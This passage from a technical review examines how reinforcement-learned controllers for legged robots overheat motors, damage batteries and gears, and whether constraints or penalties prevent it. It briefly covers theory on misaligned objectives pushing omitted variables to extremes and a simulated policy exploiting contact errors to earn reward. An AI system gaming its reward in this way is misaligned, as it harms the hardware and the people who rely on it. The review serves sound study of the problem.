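For slip, *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) moves the constraints out of training and into the controller below the policy. This controller solves an optimization problem with whole-body constraints, whereas an ordinary PD controller follows the policy's targets regardless of what happens at the feet. The researchers ran the same policy with both controllers at a commanded 1 m/s. They wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic and laid oil-coated film on the floor, then recorded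 slip length, collisions and constraint violations. This kind of test could show whether a slip limit holds outside simulation, which the Raibo data could not.

### A limit on power for a walking humanoid

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, limited energy use on BRUCE, a 70 cm humanoid that weighs 4.8 kg. The cost is the mechanical power of the leg motors:

cost = Σ abs(torque × joint speed)

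At a walking speed of 0.1 m/s, the energy limit was 60 joules per 24-second run, or 2.5 W on average. A second constraint kept the policy symmetric. On the real robot, at about 0.12 m/s, the motors delivered 1.75 W, compared with 3.91 W for an ordinary learned policy with an energy penalty and 9.12 W for a conventional model-based controller.

The constrained robot therefore kept its power limit on hardware. It also walked with straighter knees and less knee torque, which probably reduced heating, as it did on the Go2. But the constraint cost is zero when a motor holds a load without moving. Huang and colleagues report no motor temperatures, and BRUCE would be a poor test of overheating anyway because its leg motors are liquid-cooled.

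BRUCE has no precise force sensors under its feet, so they take the lower knee torque as a sign of lighter steps. But motor torque is weak evidence about the load on the gears. During training, foot force above 50 newtons and foot speed during contact remained ordinary penalties in the reward.

Huang and colleagues tried to turn more of these penalties into constraints. When they added limits on slip, foot clearance and self-collision, the simulated robot fell sooner. The Lagrangian method came closer to meeting the slip limit than the barrier and P3O methods, which did not meet it, and no method met the self-collision limit. With two constraints, the Lagrangian method gave the most stable training of the four methods tested, while the barrier was sensitive to its settings. Kim and colleagues had chosen the barrier partly because they considered Lagrangian methods unstable, so the best algorithm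 seems to depend on the robot and the set-up.

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes the same difficulty more generally. Constraint settings that work on quadrupeds often make a humanoid too cautious or prevent training from converging. Its method instead limits how abruptly a Unitree G1 moves at each step, with separate limits for the upper and lower body. Smooth joint motion may soften landings, but it doesn't limit foot force.

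The number of constraints can't be the whole explanation, because CaT handled more than 60 individual limits on Solo-12 and about a dozen kinds of limit on the two-legged Bolt. However, Bolt has only six joints, and CaT doesn't need a network to predict costs. The five-constraint test on BRUCE relied on such a network for the three added limits.

### Loads that nobody listed

Constrained reinforcement learning doesn't limit loads that are missing from its list of constraints. In *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024), an unconstrained load probably damaged the robot's batteries.

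Solo-12 learned to climb, leap and crawl using a depth camera, under constraints on joint torque, speed, acceleration and angle, as well as foot force and collisions. In successful simulated runs, the policy exceeded the torque limit less than 4% of the time on most obstacles. The real robot got past 85% of its obstacles, including a 40 cm step, about one and a half times the robot's height.

Chane-Sane and colleagues report that the policy respected the motor limits but was likely reaching the battery's current limit. They had not expected this, so they did not include the battery limit in the simulator or the constraints. Exceeding it probably damaged the batteries, which made the problem worse as the tests went on. They give no measurements of battery current or of torque on the real robot to confirm this diagnosis. The case still closely fits the pattern of a policy that keeps its limits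 but damages something else.

Limits on individual joints don't ensure that the robot stays within its battery's power limit. The CaT experiments on the same robot allowed each joint 3 newton-meters and 16 radians per second, or 48 W of mechanical power. Twelve joints at both limits would need 576 W, plus the power lost as heat in the windings. Walking uses far less, but a leap drives many joints hard at once. A limit on total power at each time step would directly constrain these peaks. The energy limit used on BRUCE would not be enough, because it averages power over the whole run.

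Another example is the backflip that Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained a Unitree Go1 to perform in *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots*. They set limits on joint angle, speed and torque, and on contact between the body and the ground. None of their costs covers the force of the landing, although landing probably loads the gears more than any other part of the motion.

Adding one constraint can even worsen a load that has no constraint of its own. In a small simulated example by Kim and colleagues, a robot's body touched the ground too often and its feet slid at 1.10 m/s on average. Constraining body contact eliminated the unwanted contact but raised the slip speed to 1.44 m/s. Also limiting slip to 0.1 m/s reduced it to 0.05 m/s.

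### Averages that hide peaks

An average limit can miss exactly the loads that break gears. Suppose the force on a foot is 50 newtons for 95% of the time it touches the ground and 1,000 newtons for the other 5%:

0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 97.5 newtons

The foot stays within the 100-newton limit on average force, although some of its impacts reach 1,000 newtons. If damage grows with the fifth power of force, as in the earlier fatigue example, its impacts do almost 5,700 times as much damage as a steady 97.5 newtons would.

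Limiting how often the force exceeds a threshold catches such peaks but doesn't account for their size. With a threshold of 200 newtons, an impact of 250 counts as much as one of 1,000. CaT's termination probability, however, grows with the excess, up to the largest recent value. Engineers could also constrain the average of a steep function, such as the fifth power of the force, so that the largest impacts dominate the average.

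Violations can also concentrate on one kind of terrain. Kim and colleagues trained on five types of terrain in equal proportion. A policy that exceeded a limit 12.5% of the time on stairs and never elsewhere would have an overall rate of 2.5%, and would pass. A robot that works mainly on stairs needs a separate limit for stairs.

### Can a constraint limit heat?

For heat, an average is the right quantity to limit, because a motor's temperature follows its average squared torque. But constraining the temperature itself would run into the same time-scale mismatch that led Qian and colleagues to use a CBF penalty.

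A constraint could use a faster stand-in. The Go2's front hip motor can sustain about 4.5 newton-meters in a 25 °C room, so its limit would be:

average torque² ≤ 4.5² ≈ 20 (newton-meters)²

With warm neighboring parts, the limit falls to about 15. Each motor needs its own constraint, because a total can hide one overloaded motor.

The steady-state temperatures that Ségas and colleagues predict would be a better quantity to constrain, since they also depend on joint speed and on heat from other motors. A Lagrangian method could take a limit of, say, 80 °C and find the penalty weight itself, instead of using a preset one. Ségas and colleagues did not compare the two approaches, so it is unclear whether the constraint would train as reliably as the fixed penalty.

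Such a constraint would also have to hold for each way of using the robot. If training mixes standing, slow walking and fast walking with a payload, the average over all runs may stay within the limit even if half an hour of fast walking overheats a motor. Applying the limit to the most demanding condition would avoid this, but could restrict the robot needlessly in easier conditions.

### When the simulator is wrong

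Constrained training checks the limits in simulation, so a constraint is only as accurate as the simulated load. Simulation and hardware seem to agree well for quantities that robots measure well. Raibo exceeded its torque limit at 0.1% of its joints in simulation and 0.2% outdoors, although the terrain differed. BRUCE's constrained policy used about 2.2 W in simulation and 1.75 W on the real robot. The policy with an energy penalty used more power on the real robot (3.9 W) than in simulation (3.1 W).

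Foot force is harder to simulate, partly because the simulated force of an impact can depend on the time step, as explained earlier. With CaT's 5-millisecond steps, a landing that just meets the 50-newton limit in simulation could average 125 newtons on a real robot whose foot stops in 2 milliseconds. Such an error is a bigger problem for a fixed limit than for a penalty, because the limit only works if the simulated force is accurate.

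Engineers can lower the limit to leave a margin, but they need to know roughly how large the error is. They also can't lower it too far, because the feet still have to carry the robot's weight.

A force model based on measurements could narrow the gap. Hu and colleagues trained a force predictor with sensor insoles but used it only as a penalty in the reward. Its predictions could also serve as the cost in a constraint, though they would still miss the sharpest peaks.

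### Are limits easier to choose than weights?

Despite these gaps, supporters of constrained training can still prefer it because a list of limits is easier to write and correct than a set of weights. In the small example with the sliding robot, Kim and colleagues also tried to fix the same problems with penalties, which took nine training runs instead of the three used with constraints. A weight of 100 on body contact almost doubled the slip, and a slip weight of 10,000 stopped the sliding but slowed the robot down. When they later rewarded the desired gait, slip rose again. With constraints, slip also rose after they added the gait limit, from 0.05 to 0.09 m/s, but it stayed below its limit of 0.1 m/s.

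Limits also carried over between robots better than tuned rewards did. Kim and colleagues tuned a conventional reward with twelve terms for Raibo, then used it for ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy. ANYmal C followed commands poorly and held its hips at odd angles. The policy trained with constraints kept its performance when they adjusted the torque weight only for mass. On Raibo, the conventional policy followed commands more accurately, but the difference almost disappeared when both methods used the same speed-tracking formula.

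*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) removed the reward altogether. The task was to make Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs with wheels, stand up from random positions. In simulation, five hand-written reward functions failed to bring it to the target pose. A Lagrangian method that used only constraints succeeded, and its policy also worked on the real robot. The constraints covered the final pose, falls, body contact, tilt and a maximum hip speed of 2 radians per second. None limited torque, heat or impact force, so the robot could have met them all while overloading a motor.

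The argument is strongest for limits that an engineer can look up. Kim and colleagues took the ranges for joint torque and speed directly from each robot's description file, but chose the slip limit by looking at training logs. Huang and colleagues tried five energy limits, from 20 to 100 joules, and kept the one that saved the most energy without making the robot fall. A robot's description file doesn't usually list how much torque a motor can sustain next to another hot motor, or how many hard landings a gear can withstand. Engineers have to measure those limits first, and the thermal models and gear tests described earlier show how much work that takes.

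## Does optimization cause the stress, or would any controller cause it?

Hard tasks and weak motors explain some of the reported damage. But several robots did the same task with far less stress after their designers changed the reward, so the task alone did not cause the stress in those cases. Training could have caused it in two ways. Overloading a part may have earned extra reward, in which case training would have favored it. Or overloading may not have affected the reward, in which case the load on each part would have depended on the gait the policy happened to learn.

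### Pressure: overload that earns reward

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014) writes that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result can be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this claim. They describe the world as a list of attributes. For a walking robot, these could be how accurately it follows speed commands, how far each motor is below its temperature limit, and how much rubber is left on each foot. More of each attribute is better, and each has a lowest possible value. The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one leaves less for the others. The reward depends on only some of them.

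Their first theorem states that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the reward is at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose a motor still had some thermal margin in the final state. The robot could give up a little of that margin to follow commands more accurately, which would raise the reward, so the state could not have been final.

A second theorem gives conditions under which this does serious harm. Loosely, it assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If an attribute the reward omits can also fall low enough, optimizing that reward eventually pushes people's well-being below any given level.

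Real robots don't meet all the assumptions. The most doubtful one is that giving up an unmentioned attribute always helps a mentioned one. When Fu and colleagues penalized only energy use, torque and foot slip, both unmentioned in the reward, also fell. The theorems also assume that the reward keeps growing with each mentioned attribute, but a speed-tracking reward stops growing once the robot matches the command. Training stops after a set number of updates, so the optimization isn't complete, as the theorems require. Thermal shutdown also limits how hot a motor can get, so the loss can't grow without bound.

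Two online essays question Russell's remark. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that the remark is likely true when optimization drives the variables in the objective to unusual values, but suggests that it might not hold when those variables need only reach plausible values. A commanded walking speed of 1 m/s is plausible, so by this argument it should stress the hardware less than a reward for top speed.

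*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only if the environment is perfectly known. Robot training adds uncertainty by randomly varying friction and other conditions. This discourages a gait that works only at one exact friction value, because the simulated robot would often fall. But it doesn't protect motors from overheating if the simulator leaves out motor temperature, because the simulated motors never fail from heat.

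### Indifference: overload that costs nothing

Suppose two joints must together supply 10 newton-meters, and each may supply up to 10. Every way of dividing the load keeps both joints within their limits. If the reward depends only on the total, a 10/0 split and a 5/5 split score the same. But heat grows with the square of torque, so the hottest motor generates four times as much heat with the 10/0 split (10² = 100, compared with 5² = 25).

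Training doesn't favor either split. If every split were equally likely, the busier motor would generate about 2.3 times as much heat on average as it would with an even split.

Now suppose an uneven split makes the robot slightly faster, which earns a small bonus:

bonus = 0.001 × difference between the two torques

The 10/0 split now earns 0.01 points more than 5/5. Nothing offsets this advantage, so a perfect optimizer would always choose 10/0. Real training is noisy and might fail to find such a small gain.

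A penalty on the sum of the squared torques works very differently in the two situations:

| Penalty weight | Best split without the bonus | Best split with the bonus | Heat in the hottest motor with the bonus, relative to 5/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 10/0 | 4 times |
| 0.0001 | 5/5 | 10/0 | 4 times |
| 0.0002 | 5/5 | 7.5/2.5 | 2.25 times |
| 0.001 | 5/5 | 5.5/4.5 | 1.21 times |

If the split doesn't affect the reward, even the smallest penalty is enough in principle to produce an even split, but if an uneven split increases the reward, the penalty has to outweigh that increase.

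Designers can use this difference as a test by penalizing the stress and checking what the robot loses. By this test, most of the heat in the Go2 baseline of Ségas and colleagues did little for performance, because their temperature-based reward removed it and the robot tracked speed only slightly worse on stairs. Some of the heat may also have come from holding a set body height, which the designers had built into the baseline's reward.

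Müller and colleagues trained a policy to keep the neck motor of the snowman robot Olaf cool, and it held the head less precisely than a policy that let the motor run hotter.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows for both kinds of overload. In the worst case, a robot gives up a large amount of an attribute the reward omits for almost no gain, and the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. To get a better result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an "efficient" robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one the reward includes. A person can then guarantee improvement by regularly updating the reward to cover the attributes that currently matter most, as long as the robot doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to react.

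Robot designers already do something similar. Inami and colleagues, for example, penalized torque at the joints that had run hottest in practice. But a policy that overheats a motor for no gain isn't efficient in this sense, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Hardware can also break before the designers can update the reward.

### Comparisons with manufacturers' controllers

The wheeled Go2-W overheated under its built-in controller. Heat built up in much the same way under the rough-terrain policy that Matsuzawa and colleagues trained, which suggests a shared cause in the robot's leg geometry and cooling. However, the manufacturer's unpublished controller may also have been optimized, so the comparison doesn't show how a controller designed without optimization would behave.

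Outside events can also heat the motors. During one run in December, the robot's wheels became tangled with another robot's. The motors kept pushing until the robot came free, and their temperature rose sharply.

*Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer comparison, because the built-in controller in its tests follows a hand-designed motion. The paper's training method, HUMANUP, teaches a Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up after a fall. Under the built-in controller, the robot props itself up with its arms, slides its torso forward into a squat and then straightens up. The learned policy relies more on the legs, whose motors can produce up to 83 newton-meters, compared with 25 for the arm motors.

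The built-in controller heated the arm motors significantly more than the learned policy did. It also took nearly 11 seconds to get the robot up, while the learned policy took about 6. A hand-designed motion can therefore put more stress on weak motors than a learned one.

In the second of two training stages, the reward's weight on upper-body torque was 5,000 times smaller than its general torque weight, and its weight on exceeding the upper-body torque limits was 500 times smaller than its general torque-limit weight. If the general terms exclude the upper body, as the separate entries suggest, the policy could have loaded the arms with almost no penalty.

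Even so, the policy used the legs more. But the second stage also rewarded the policy for following a motion found in the first stage, slowed down by a factor of eight, so it had limited freedom to shift the load. In the first stage, the designers directly rewarded a growing load on the legs, which a robot needs to stand up, by giving a point for each step in which the force on the feet increased.

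The temperature comparison by He et al. uses averages for the upper body, lower body and waist, which can hide a single hot motor. They also don't report whether the real robot's torques stayed within their limits.

Their simulations show that two policies can be about equally successful while loading the motors very differently. One comparison policy used rewards designed for animated characters. It got up from its back in 93% of tests, compared with 95% for HUMANUP, but used about seven times as much mechanical power and kept jumping after it had stood up. The comparison also included this safety score:

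score = 1 − ½ × (average torque as a fraction of the limit) − ½ × (share of torques above 80% of the limit)

HUMANUP scored 0.93 and the comparison policy 0.72. Most of the extra effort did not improve task success, which fits the indifference account. Some of it may still have increased reward in ways the success rate doesn't measure.

### Damage during experiments

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, trained a 1.35 m tall G1 robot to imitate athletic moves from videos of people. The moves included kicks and a forward jump of more than a meter. The reward penalized violations of the joint position, speed and torque limits, as well as torque itself, abrupt changes in output and foot slip. Even so, the joint motors overheated rapidly, and two G1 robots broke during data collection.

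Gao and colleagues wanted to use recordings from the real robot to correct errors in their simulator, but the damage limited how many motions they could record. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded motions, so they recorded 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints.

It is unclear whether optimization caused the damage, although the penalties appear to have failed to protect the hardware. Any controller that makes a robot jump a meter also has to land it, and no other controller performed the same moves for comparison. Gao and colleagues don't report which parts broke or whether the real robot kept its joint limits.

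Simulator errors may also have contributed. The robots broke while running policies trained before the simulator was corrected. After further training in the corrected simulator with the same reward, the robot performed one of the moves with less jerky leg motion, so some of the jerkiness seems to have come from the mismatch between simulation and reality. No motor temperatures were reported for either version.

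*The Open Ant* shows more clearly that weak hardware can cause stress. Both versions of this small robot learned to walk with the same algorithm and reward. The lighter version's knee motors are too weak for its weight and repeatedly gave overheating warnings. The heavier version's knees need about 0.66 newton-meters of torque, which is below the nominal 0.82.

The researchers then tested the motors without a learned policy. They placed a heavy load on each robot to stall its joints and commanded a constant downward torque for an hour. One of the lighter version's knee motors shut down after about 30 minutes, at 72 °C. The heavier version's motors kept working, and metal heat sinks helped keep them below their own cutoff of 80 °C. The lighter version's motors can therefore overheat without a learned policy.

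Damage from poor assembly can also look like damage from a policy. One of the robot's legs broke during a learning experiment, and the researchers noticed that the leg was missing a screw, which could have changed how it carried its load.

In the same project's early simulations, some policies earned high rewards by jittering the feet rapidly between extreme commands. Errors in the simulated contact with the floor turned this jitter into forward motion, but it did not work on the real robot. The researchers removed the jitter by adjusting the softness and damping of the simulated contacts. They don't report that it damaged a real robot, but the example shows that training can find extreme behavior when that behavior earns reward.

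Payload and weather also affect the overheating cases from earlier sections, but neither payload nor air temperature made overheating unavoidable for the Go2. The baseline policy overheated even without a payload, and the thermally trained policy completed the same tests in slightly warmer rooms. No such comparison exists for the A1 that heated up in summer weather with DreamWaQ, and the weather may have been a major cause.

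### How well do the cases fit the pattern?

A case fully fits the pattern if the policy kept its penalized limits but stressed the hardware in another way. The table lists the closest matches first.

| Case | What the training penalized or limited | Were the limits shown to hold? | Reported stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoloParkour, climbing quadruped | Joint torque, speed, acceleration and angle, foot force, collisions | Torque mostly, in simulation; no figures from the real robot | Batteries probably damaged |
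| Olaf's neck, without the thermal penalty | Squared torque, joint positions near their limits | Positions reportedly yes; torque not reported | Motor at 100 °C |
| Go2 carrying 5 kg | Joint power and its distribution | Not compared with motor limits | Thermal shutdown after 19 minutes |
| Go2-W, rough-terrain policy | Torque and position limits, foot slip, unequal leg torque | Not reported | Heat built up in certain joints |
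| G1, athletic moves | Position, speed and torque limits, torque, foot slip | Not reported | Overheating, two damaged robots |
| A1 carrying 3 kg, two baselines | Mainly abrupt or poorly postured motion, not torque | Not reported | Overheating after about 5 and 7 minutes |
| Soccer humanoids, early policies | Not described | Simulator capped motor torque | Broken knee gears |
| Open Ant, lighter version | Nothing | No penalized limits to keep | Overheating knee motors |

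SoloParkour is the closest match, although it diagnoses a battery overload without measuring current. The evidence of stress is stronger for Olaf's neck, because Müller and colleagues measured the motor temperature. The neck fits the pattern for joint positions, but not clearly for torque.

The Go2 baseline is mainly an example of a failed proxy, because penalizing power did not keep the motors cool. Olaf's weak torque penalty failed in a similar way, and so did minimizing torque for one of the tools Wu and colleagues simulated.

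For the Go2-W and the athletic G1, the rewards penalized limit violations, but the papers don't report whether the real robots stayed within the limits. Each robot may have kept its penalized limits and been stressed in another way, or it may simply have exceeded them. Joint torques and speeds logged up to the moment of failure would help settle the question, and Matsuzawa and colleagues already log torque estimates from the motors.

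The last three cases in the table provide little evidence about penalized limits, because the soccer robots' rewards are unknown and the other rewards had no torque penalty.

These cases can't show how common the problem is, because researchers report failures unevenly. Researchers who introduce a thermal method need a baseline that overheats, and a heavy payload makes overheating more likely. Papers on other subjects often mention damage only briefly. Gao and colleagues mention their broken robots to explain why they collected so little data, and Haarnoja and colleagues don't report how many gears broke.

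Short tests also miss slow failures. A six-second getting-up motion is too short to show whether a motor would overheat after half an hour of repeated use. Long periods without failure, such as the three months Hwangbo and colleagues reported, are just as hard to interpret if nobody measures wear.

Ségas and colleagues come closest to giving a failure rate, with ten thermal shutdowns in 21 runs. But they chose those runs to test a thermal model, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.
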